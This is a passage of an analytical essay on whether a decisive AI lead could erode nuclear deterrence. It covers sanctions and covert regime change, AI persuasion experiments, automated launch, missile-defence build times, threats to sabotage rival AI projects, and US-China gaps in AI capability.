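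Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the record of using sanctions, information and cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed states is "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". But North Korea has been able to keep trading with China, which does not want it to collapse. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points to Chinese coal and food as a source of influence over Pyongyang. China can therefore put far more economic pressure on North Korea than the United States can. An American lead in AI would not change that unless the United States could also use it to persuade or force China to cooperate.

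### Covert operations against the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the same year the United States began covert operations to break it up. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified records to list 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The six covert operations that backed separatists or other opponents inside the Soviet Union all failed, as did the seven that targeted its allies in Eastern Europe.

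The Soviet bomb did not prevent subversion, but it may have helped to prevent open intervention. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, says Washington immediately ruled out open intervention against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies because it feared a third world war. The Soviet army caused much of that fear, especially in the early years, when Moscow had few bombs.

Nuclear weapons also probably don't explain why the operations failed, since the seven allied governments survived too and none of them had nuclear weapons. Judging by O'Rourke's figures for all 64 covert attempts, the choice of method probably mattered more.

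| Method | Attempts | American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding armed dissidents | 35 | 4 (11%) |
| Backing a military coup | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Influencing elections | 16 | 12 (75%) |

The success rate for elections overstates how much American support mattered, because many of the parties the United States backed were already ahead in the polls. Coups require disloyal officers, and election interference requires a competitive vote. The Soviet Union had neither, so the United States had to rely on dissidents who were much weaker than the state they opposed. O'Rourke found that the easiest targets were weak states, democracies and American allies.

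In *Roundtable 13-3*, a discussion of the book, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) report that governments that survived an American attempt to overthrow them were considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States afterwards. This is a serious risk if the surviving government has nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons may also give a regime some indirect protection against coups. Rulers guard against coups by promoting loyalists and having several security agencies watch each other. O'Rourke notes that these precautions tend to make an army worse at fighting a war, which leaves the regime more exposed to invasion. A ruler whose missiles deter invasion takes less of a risk when he chooses his generals for loyalty.

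### Leaflets, loudspeakers and leaks

North Korea reacts strongly to information from outside. In August 2015 South Korea resumed loudspeaker broadcasts across the border after landmines maimed two of its soldiers. North Korea fired shells across the border and put its front-line troops on a war footing. Within a week North Korea expressed regret over the soldiers' injuries, and South Korea switched off the loudspeakers. In June 2020, after defectors sent leaflets north by balloon, North Korea blew up the inter-Korean liaison office. South Korea banned the leaflets that December, but its Constitutional Court overturned the ban in 2023.

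A film also provoked North Korea. In late 2014, hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published stolen emails shortly before the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim. The US government blamed North Korea. After the hackers threatened cinemas, Sony cancelled the film's main release, then showed it online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

These reactions suggest that Kim regards foreign information as a real danger to his rule. They also won some concessions, but it is hard to attribute those to his nuclear weapons, because he used artillery, explosives and hacking, and South Korea would have had reason to fear his artillery even if he had no nuclear weapons.

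The threat of nuclear retaliation has not stopped subversion and propaganda against nuclear-armed democracies either. Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails during the 2016 American election, while a company in St Petersburg ran fake American accounts on social media. President Obama responded by expelling 35 Russian diplomats and imposing sanctions. In France, leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared two days before the final round of the 2017 presidential election, which he won easily. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese propaganda network that had attracted very little interest from real users. Nobody has reliably measured how many votes such operations change.

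### What a deterrent still prevents

A nuclear-armed regime can face constant pressure and still be very hard to overthrow. Four of the six overt regime changes in O'Rourke's data followed a failed covert attempt against the same country. In Panama, for example, the United States spent two years trying to remove Manuel Noriega covertly, then invaded in December 1989 and had him in custody within weeks. Such an invasion would probably be too dangerous against a nuclear-armed regime.

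The 1956 Hungarian uprising shows what can happen when outside encouragement comes without military support. Radio Free Europe, which the CIA secretly funded, had been broadcasting to Hungarians for years, and many of those who rose against their government that autumn expected American help. Hungary had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union, which protected its government, did. President Eisenhower sent no help, partly because he feared war with the Soviet Union, and Soviet troops crushed the uprising.

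Western governments sanctioned Russia and armed Ukraine but refused to send their own forces to fight. President Biden said in 2022 that a direct clash would mean a third world war. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons to deter Western intervention in 2011.

An article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy argues that leaders accept much less risk to overthrow a hostile government than to rescue a friendly one. A hostile government's nuclear weapons probably reinforce this caution.

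### What an AI lead adds

#### Chips and rented models

Control of advanced chips is already a means of pressure. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has since invested heavily in making its own. China can also retaliate, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in many electronic products and weapons. It expanded its export controls on them in October 2025. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend some of their latest restrictions for a year.

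AI models could give the leading state similar leverage. If another country's factories and hospitals ran on rented foreign models, the supplier could threaten to switch the models off. A more open country would have far more to lose than North Korea, which is already cut off from most foreign technology. The open country could avoid the danger by refusing foreign models or using ones that anyone can download, but its economy might then grow more slowly.

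#### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on whether AI could improve propaganda is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

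The humans had good reasons to try hard, as the researchers offered most of the groups prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
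| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. The gap narrowed after coaching, but the improvement in the debaters' own performance was too small to rule out chance.

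The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were roughly as persuasive as accurate ones.

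In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

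#### Persuasion behind censorship

A foreign government would have trouble recreating these conditions in a dictatorship. Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers to take part in a conversation, and warn that people who would not choose to do so might respond differently. They also note that persuasive AI may not be able to reach its targets. Most North Koreans have no access to the global internet, and China blocks the main Western chatbots. Leaflets and loudspeaker broadcasts do cross borders, but they don't allow the rapid exchange that made the AI so effective.

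A campaign's effect on national opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. If it persuades 1 percent of a population to have one conversation, and that conversation shifts each participant's view by 12.9 points, the national average moves by only about 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the study, about 0.02 points remain months later. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody has yet shown that their effects add up. Russians are easier to reach than North Koreans, but the Russian government has been restricting foreign messaging services.

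Tailoring each message to its reader might make it more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation made little difference.

Changing opinions is also only part of bringing down a police state. Many people may already dislike the regime but stay quiet because they are afraid or do not know whether their neighbours would join a protest. An AI system might help opponents organise in secret, but they would be in danger if the police could find a foreign chatbot on their phones.

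#### Surveillance and advice

The lagging regime can use AI against its opponents too. A secret police force that once needed thousands of people to read letters and listen to calls could have software search every message for signs of dissent. It would not need the world's best model for this. An enemy can break into a surveillance system, as Israel did with Iran's street cameras, but most domestic opponents lack the abilities of Israeli intelligence.

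A leading state might aim its persuasion at the rival's leaders instead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work very well on an unaided person but suggests that AI advisers could protect leaders, partly because the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. Hackenburg's results cast some doubt on that advantage, since participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An adviser that could check the claims would still be useful, provided the leader trusted it. Leaders who rely on a model from the leading state would be much more vulnerable, because the model's makers could influence the advice.

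### Outgrowing a rival and the Soviet collapse

The more ambitious plan is to outgrow a rival economically until it gives in or collapses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes Russia as a plausible target because it can barely compete in AI. If American and Chinese factories began building more factories with hardly any human labour, Russia's oil and trade would matter less and less. Unless a country such as China supplied it with chips and models, Russia would eventually have little influence beyond its nuclear weapons. According to the essay, the plan would probably not work against China, which has its own AI industry.

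North Korea is a hard case for this argument because its regime has not yielded to opponents about a thousand times richer. The American economy is now 15 times the size of Russia's. If it grew by 30 percent a year while Russia's grew by 3 percent, it would take about 18 years to become a thousand times larger.

Being outgrown is also less painful than being under sanctions. Economists have estimated that multilateral sanctions cut growth by around two percentage points a year, which leaves people poorer than they would have been. In the example, the growth gap is 27 points, but Russians still get 3 percent richer each year. Envy might make them demand change, and their government might struggle to match new weapons, but neither forces it to surrender. The leading state would have to use its wealth to harm Russia, for instance by paying Russia's remaining customers to buy elsewhere.

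The essay's historical evidence is the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, after a long arms race with a richer rival. The race was a burden on the Soviet economy. By common American estimates, that economy was about half the size of the American one, and the armed forces took around 15 percent of its output.

But the Soviet Union had spent heavily on its military for decades without collapsing. In the mid-1980s the price of oil, its most important export, fell by about half. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending troops to save them. Nationalist movements in the Soviet republics then took advantage of these changes. An attempted coup by hardliners in August 1991 destroyed most of the central government's remaining authority.

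Other communist rulers survived severe pressure. China's leaders sent the army against protesters in 1989. North Korea's kept control during a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, years before the country's first nuclear test. Economic decline seems to make collapse more likely, but much depends on whether the rulers are willing to use force and whether their soldiers obey. AI could make rulers less dependent on their soldiers if machines took over some of the repression.

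The Soviet collapse shows that a huge nuclear arsenal cannot save a regime from its own people. It is much weaker evidence that an outside power can cause such a collapse and control the result. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because his administration worried about who would get the Soviet warheads. The United States later paid to help secure and dismantle many of them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their territory by 1996, but Russia kept thousands, and its new government could still threaten American cities.

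## What the lagging state can do, and how long it has

A nuclear-armed government that sees its missiles becoming easier to find, or its rival building a missile shield, can respond before it is attacked. It can make its forces harder to destroy, find other ways to retaliate, slow down its rival's AI, or start a war while it still has a deterrent. The table gives rough judgements of what each response would involve.

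| Reply | Time needed | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse forces and raise alert | Days | Wear on equipment and crews | Rival mistakes it for preparation to attack |
| Launch on warning | Days with sensors in place, years without | Satellites and radars | War by false alarm |
| Automated launch | Months to years | Low next to new missiles | Software errors or hacking |
| Decoys and concealment | Months | Low | False confidence if the rival sees through them |
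| More missiles and warheads | Years | High | Rival strikes before they are ready |
| New delivery systems that avoid missile defences | A decade or more | High | Accidents |
| Smuggled devices | Uncertain | Low | Discovery, theft or unauthorised use |
| Biological or high-fallout weapons | Uncertain | Moderate | Deaths at home and in uninvolved countries |
| A patron's protection | Weeks to sign a treaty | Loss of independence | Patron backs out in a crisis |
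| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Months to years of preparation | Low | Retaliation |
| Strike before the window closes | Minutes to days | Possibly the regime itself | Nuclear war |

### Dispersal and higher alert

The lagging state can respond fastest with weapons it already has. In the earlier example of a 600-warhead arsenal, a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of the warheads and about 5 of the rest got through. Building 400 more warheads would raise the number that get through to 8. Sending missile trucks and submarines out of their bases, so that 40 percent of the original 600 warheads survive instead of 10 percent, would raise it to 19. The new warheads might take four years to build, while the trucks could leave within days.

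Dispersal works only if the government trusts its officers with nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping has purged leaders of the force that operates China's land-based missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. He would then have to hand them over quickly in a crisis, possibly while his rival watched.

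A state with working sensors can also adopt launch on warning just by changing its orders. It then risks launching on a false alarm for as long as the policy lasts. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be almost 10 percent.

### Letting a computer launch

A government that fears losing its leaders, or the few minutes they need to decide, could let a computer launch its missiles. Russia's Perimeter system leaves the last step to an officer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that a fully automatic system would have to withstand false data fed to it by enemies, which AI developers have found very hard to achieve, and that no data from nuclear wars exists to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control,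 but Russia has made no such pledge.

The obvious danger of an automatic launch system is that it could launch by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and did not pass the warning on, but an automatic system might have launched.

Automation could still be tempting because it may make threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there. In one version President Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when it detected NATO's attack. The table shows the effect of automation.

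| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

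In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. But more than 40 percent still supported defying the automated threat. The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates of that risk when the threat was automated, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

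The study has several limits. Participants read that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government would probably have doubts. The sample of politicians was small, and each saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The threat in the study also supported an invasion. A threat to retaliate against a disarming strike is more believable, so automation may add less to it. Automation would mainly help a lagging state by allowing it to retaliate even after its leaders were dead.

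### Other weapons and other people's weapons

Russia has spent years on weapons meant to get around missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that would cross an ocean underwater, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach from an unexpected direction. In 2018 Putin presented both as a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. American officials linked a 2019 explosion that killed at least five people to work on Burevestnik. Russia announced successful tests of both weapons in October 2025, more than 20 years after the American withdrawal. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, which might be a more direct answer to interceptors in orbit.

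Instead of relying on missiles, a state could threaten to smuggle a nuclear device into its rival's territory. This would be cheap, and missile interceptors could not stop it. But the threat deters only if the rival knows about it, and the rival would then search for the device. If it found the device, it would have a strong reason to attack. The state would also have to trust a few people abroad with a nuclear weapon.

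Biological weapons, or nuclear weapons designed to produce unusually heavy fallout, could let the lagging state threaten the leading state without aiming a missile at it. Pimpale thinks a large enough stock of high-fallout weapons would probably deter even a state far ahead in AI. They would also kill people in the country that used them and in neutral countries, which might impose sanctions as soon as they learned of the plan. Pimpale also expects such weapons to lose value over time, because the leading state could prepare shelters, food supplies and medical treatment.

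A weaker state can instead rely on a stronger state's deterrent. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in which each promised military help if the other was attacked. An attacker might then have to disarm Russia as well as North Korea. This works only if the patron's arsenal is still secure and the patron would risk its cities for an ally. If Russia fell far behind in AI, it might need a patron too, and China is the only obvious candidate.

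### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A lagging state could also try to stop its rival from getting too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that would make its owner too powerful. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

The lagging state would escalate in steps. Its spies would find out what the rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders might then covertly sabotage a training run, the months-long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, build data centres far from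 cities and allow inspections, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war.

They believe that states can already deter each other this way, because data centres are hard to protect. Hypersonic missiles could destroy any data centre above ground. A large underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Sabotage from within also looks feasible. According to unconfirmed reports that Pimpale cites, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance disrupted his colleagues' training runs for months in 2024. He already had access and security was lax, so a foreign agency would probably find sabotage harder at a well-guarded laboratory.

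Delaney sets out three main objections and the replies to them:

- **Unclear triggers.** AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. The leading state could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival a clear reason to attack. On the other hand, vague limits can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful as a result.
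- **Hidden progress.** A breakthrough in algorithms could improve a model suddenly without any visible construction. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might misread what its spies report. Delaney considers a sudden jump unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.
- **Dispersed computing.** The leading state could spread training over many sites or move it underground. But most computing power is now in a few large facilities, and moving it would take years.

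Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leading state. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen, though the estimates are only one researcher's guesses.

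Sabotage is also hard to time. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyber attack together might delay the leader by some months. Destroying data centres would achieve less once the leader has trained its models, because running existing models takes far less computing power than training new ones. By the time a government has proof that a rival's AI is producing dangerous weapons, it may be too late for sabotage. Missiles aimed at American data centres might also seem to be aimed at the president, because many of the centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington.

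### How fast the leading state could build

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. Judging by past projects, this would be ambitious.

The United States put its first GMD interceptors in silos in 2004 and reached the present 44 in 2017. It awarded design contracts for the replacement in 2021 and plans the first flight test for 2029. SpaceX has deployed satellites faster. It launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink internet network in May 2019 and had more than 9,000 in orbit by the end of 2025, about 3,000 of them launched that year. At that rate, the Congressional Budget Office's design, with 7,800 orbital interceptors, would take two and a half years to launch, and the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines would take 33 years. Launching all 100,000 in two to five years would require 7 to 17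 times Starlink's 2025 rate, and each interceptor would also need a rocket motor and a sensor that can steer it into a missile.

AI cannot remove the time that physical work takes. If half of an eight-year programme is design, software and paperwork, an AI system that did all of that instantly would still leave four years of building and testing.

For example, engineers need 59 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 95 percent of the time. The United States made only 20 intercept attempts with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system between 1999 and 2023. At one test a week, 59 tests would take just over a year, and every rival with early-warning satellites would notice. Simulations could reduce the number, but engineers would still need real flights to check the simulations.

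Two to five years therefore seems plausible for surveillance satellites, better guidance and a modest layer of interceptors. Building the full shield in that time would depend on factories growing extraordinarily fast.

### How fast the lagging state could respond

China has shown how quickly a large country can expand its forces without much help from AI. It began the first of its three new silo fields in 2020, and outside researchers spotted it in satellite images the following year. *Red alert*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that calls the build-up an emergency, says the fields have 120, 110 and 90 silos. Filling the silos has taken longer than digging them, and about five years after work began, the Pentagon could say only that more than 100 held missiles.

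China's warhead buildup has also taken years. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, an increase of about 100 a year. Kristensen and his colleagues estimated roughly 500 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024*, 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, and 620 in 2026. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. China would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon still expects.

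These figures probably understate what China could do in an emergency. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has always depended on whom China's leaders see as their main adversary. American intelligence predicted in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it still had only about 200 in 2020, apparently because it didn't think it needed more. Fissile material may be a firmer limit, since Kristensen and colleagues report that China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads and would have to produce more for a much larger arsenal.

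A lagging state that relied on new warheads could therefore lose a race against a leading state that needed only two years. But the leading state has to wait for the slowest essential part of its plan. If it needs two years for tracking satellites and five for interceptors, it cannot safely attack until year five. The lagging state needs only one countermeasure that still works by then, and dispersal or decoys might be ready within months.

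Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. If the two countries turned AI into weapons equally fast, China would gain each capability about seven months after the United States did, leaving the United States little time to prepare and launch a disarming strike.

### What automated factories would change

Automated factories could make production grow much faster, especially if they built more factories. Suppose a country starts by making and launching 3,000 orbital interceptors a year, the same as Starlink's rate in 2025, and its output doubles at regular intervals.

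| Output doubles every | Time to launch 100,000 interceptors |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years |
| 11 months | Just under 5 years |
| 18 months | Almost 7 years |

The middle row has a historical precedent. The United States built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production roughly every 11 months. Robots that work around the clock and help build other robots might increase production faster. Pimpale adds that arms races used to end partly because both sides found them too expensive. If AI makes weapons cheap for only one side, that side has less reason to stop, and the other falls further behind every year.

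There are also good reasons to doubt such rapid growth. Wartime America could convert car factories and train millions of workers, whereas automated factories would need robots in numbers that nobody has yet built. Pimpale says that current AI models are poor at physical reasoning, though he expects them to improve quickly if companies pay for the right training data. Developing a new design takes longer than mass-producing an existing one. The United States ordered prototypes of the B-29 bomber in 1940 but first used it in combat in 1944. The interceptors would also need launch sites, rocket fuel and metals, and a shortage of any one could hold up the rest.

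A lagging state could also automate its own factories. China has more industry than the United States, so it might build weapons faster even with somewhat worse AI. Russia and North Korea would have much more trouble keeping up, unless China sold them the machines.

### How fear could start a war early

A lagging state may attack before its rival can disarm it, simply because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose its leaders believe they have a 60 percent chance of being overthrown within ten years if they wait. They also believe that destroying the rival's half-built satellites and data centres now would remove that danger but create a 30 percent chance of a war that brings them down. If they care only about survival, they will attack, and this could start the war even if their estimates are completely wrong.

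The leading state might sincerely promise never to use its future advantage, but once it had that advantage, nothing would force it to keep the promise. James Fearon described this as a commitment problem, one of the main reasons states fight wars that leave both worse off. Pimpale suggests that the leading state could put advanced missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the lagging state if the leading state broke a treaty. He also thinks the lagging state would do best to make a deal early, since its bargaining position gets worse every year. The terms might look very unfair, because the leading state would demand concessions based on the power it expected to have later.

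Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is a partial precedent. The US Congress had voted the year before to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent, and most of the new ships were still years from completion. Japan was also running down its oil reserves under an American embargo. Japanese leaders knew the United States was much stronger, but they expected their chances to be worse if they waited.

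The Soviet Union faced a closer equivalent in 1983, when President Reagan announced a programme, including weapons in space, to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Soviet leaders accused him of seeking the ability to strike first, but they did not attack. They looked into countermeasures, and the shield Reagan described was never built. They had time to wait and see, and attacking the United States would have meant nuclear retaliation against their own cities.

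The threat of that retaliation would still restrain a lagging state today, so a nuclear first strike is probably its least likely choice. A limited attack on satellites or data centres is easier to imagine, and it could escalate if the leading state retaliated. The leading state also has a deadline. If it learned that its rival's new submarines or standing launch orders would be ready in 18 months, it might be tempted to use an imperfect capability before then.

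## Whether the deterrent depends on parity in AI

A stronger claim about AI is that a nuclear arsenal protects a regime only while the regime's technology roughly keeps pace with its rivals'. The opposing view is that the regime needs only sufficiency, meaning enough capability to keep an attacker unsure of success, however far ahead the attacker is.

North Korea is the best evidence that nuclear weapons are enough to deter a more technologically advanced state. It is far behind the United States in almost every technology and has less than half of South Korea's population, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, he argues, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected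 it. However, no attacker has yet had the tools that a decisive AI lead might provide, so North Korea's survival doesn't show that it would be safe from them.

### Parity in what

Technological parity could mean having equally good AI models, enough chips to run them, factories to build what they design, or equally good ways of hiding and delivering weapons. Only the last protects a deterrent directly, because a rival's better model threatens a submarine only once it leads to better sensors or weapons.

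Nuclear weapons need very little modern technology. Goldstein and Salib point out that the first bombs contained no computers and that ICBMs can work with technology from the 1950s. Hiding the weapons is harder, because the defender has to know which sensors it is hiding them from. A cloth cover can hide a weapon from a camera but not from radar, and a state that doesn't know about its rival's newest sensor can't know which cover to use.

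Some proposed hiding places require no AI. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could keep missile submarines in lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where enemy navies cannot follow. An attacker could instead bombard the whole lake. If a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within 3.6 km, covering Baikal would take about 780 charges, but covering Qinghai would take only about 110. Qinghai is also so shallow that a large submarine could barely submerge, so the idea is much better for Russia than for China.

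### How large AI leads were in 2026

China's best models are usually some months behind America's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities. An American model led that index from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was only about two months behind.

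Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model controls who can use it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
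|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking only, mid-2026 | UK AISI | 4–7 months |

Small percentage differences between AI models can hide large differences in ability. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. But leading models now answer nearly every question correctly on some tests, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on difficult science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored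 96 percent, but on hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 percent. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 90 percent of the time.

A lag measured in months can also understate a sudden jump. Open-weight models have been 8 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index in 2026. Epoch AI says the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap equals about seven months of average progress, but the measured lag is four months. If a leading developer released a model tomorrow that was 20 points better, its rivals would be only one day behind by the calendar.

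The gap in hacking ability may be growing again. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, did better than earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warns that its estimate for Kimi K3 comes from a single test with 41 tasks. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. UK AISI cautions that its figure of 4–7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will match those gains.

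Chips may give the United States a more durable advantage than models do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that other states will stay close behind in AI and that computing power will be their main constraint. American companies such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI chips with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Washington needs those countries' cooperation to restrict supply. China claims Taiwan, and a war there could cut off America's own supply. American restrictions have not yet kept China far behind. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies have concentrated on open models that use "good enough" technology.

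### What could turn months into years

A seven-month lag in AI matters little if both countries need several years to build the weapons. It would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. Factories and flight tests would not become ten times faster just because research did, so the gap in fielded weapons would grow more slowly.

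A shortage of chips could have a similar effect even if both countries had the same model. If the leading state's AI agents needed six months to design a new sensor network and its software, a state with a tenth of the computing power would need five years.

Secrecy could widen the gap too. Pimpale suspects that AI companies are at similar levels largely because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. Governments might stop this if they treated AI research as a military secret. But they would also have to stop spies, and Brundage cites a 2024 RAND study that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against the most capable states.

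China could also overtake the United States. Pimpale thinks slower AI progress would favour China because it has more industrial capacity to make chips and power data centres. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, China leads in robots, while the United States leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion. If cheap robots matter more than slightly better models, China's present lag is a poor guide to who would win an arms race.

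### Which states are hardest to disarm

States that are equally far behind in AI may have very different chances of keeping their weapons safe.

| State | Where its weapons can hide | Domestic AI | Possible patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mountains, hundreds of silos, a few submarines | Months behind the United States | None |
| Russia | The world's largest territory and Arctic waters | No significant industry | China |
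| Britain | One submarine at sea | Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner | United States |
| France | At least one submarine at sea, plus aircraft at known bases | Mistral, a developer behind the frontier | United States |
| Pakistan | Trucks, in a country of about 800,000 km² | Weak | China |
| North Korea | Trucks and tunnels, in about 120,000 km² | Weak | China or Russia |

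France already has some AI capability. On Epoch's index, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored slightly below one that OpenAI had released eight months earlier. France's nuclear forces are less vulnerable than one might expect from the number of its warheads, as long as nobody can find its submarines.

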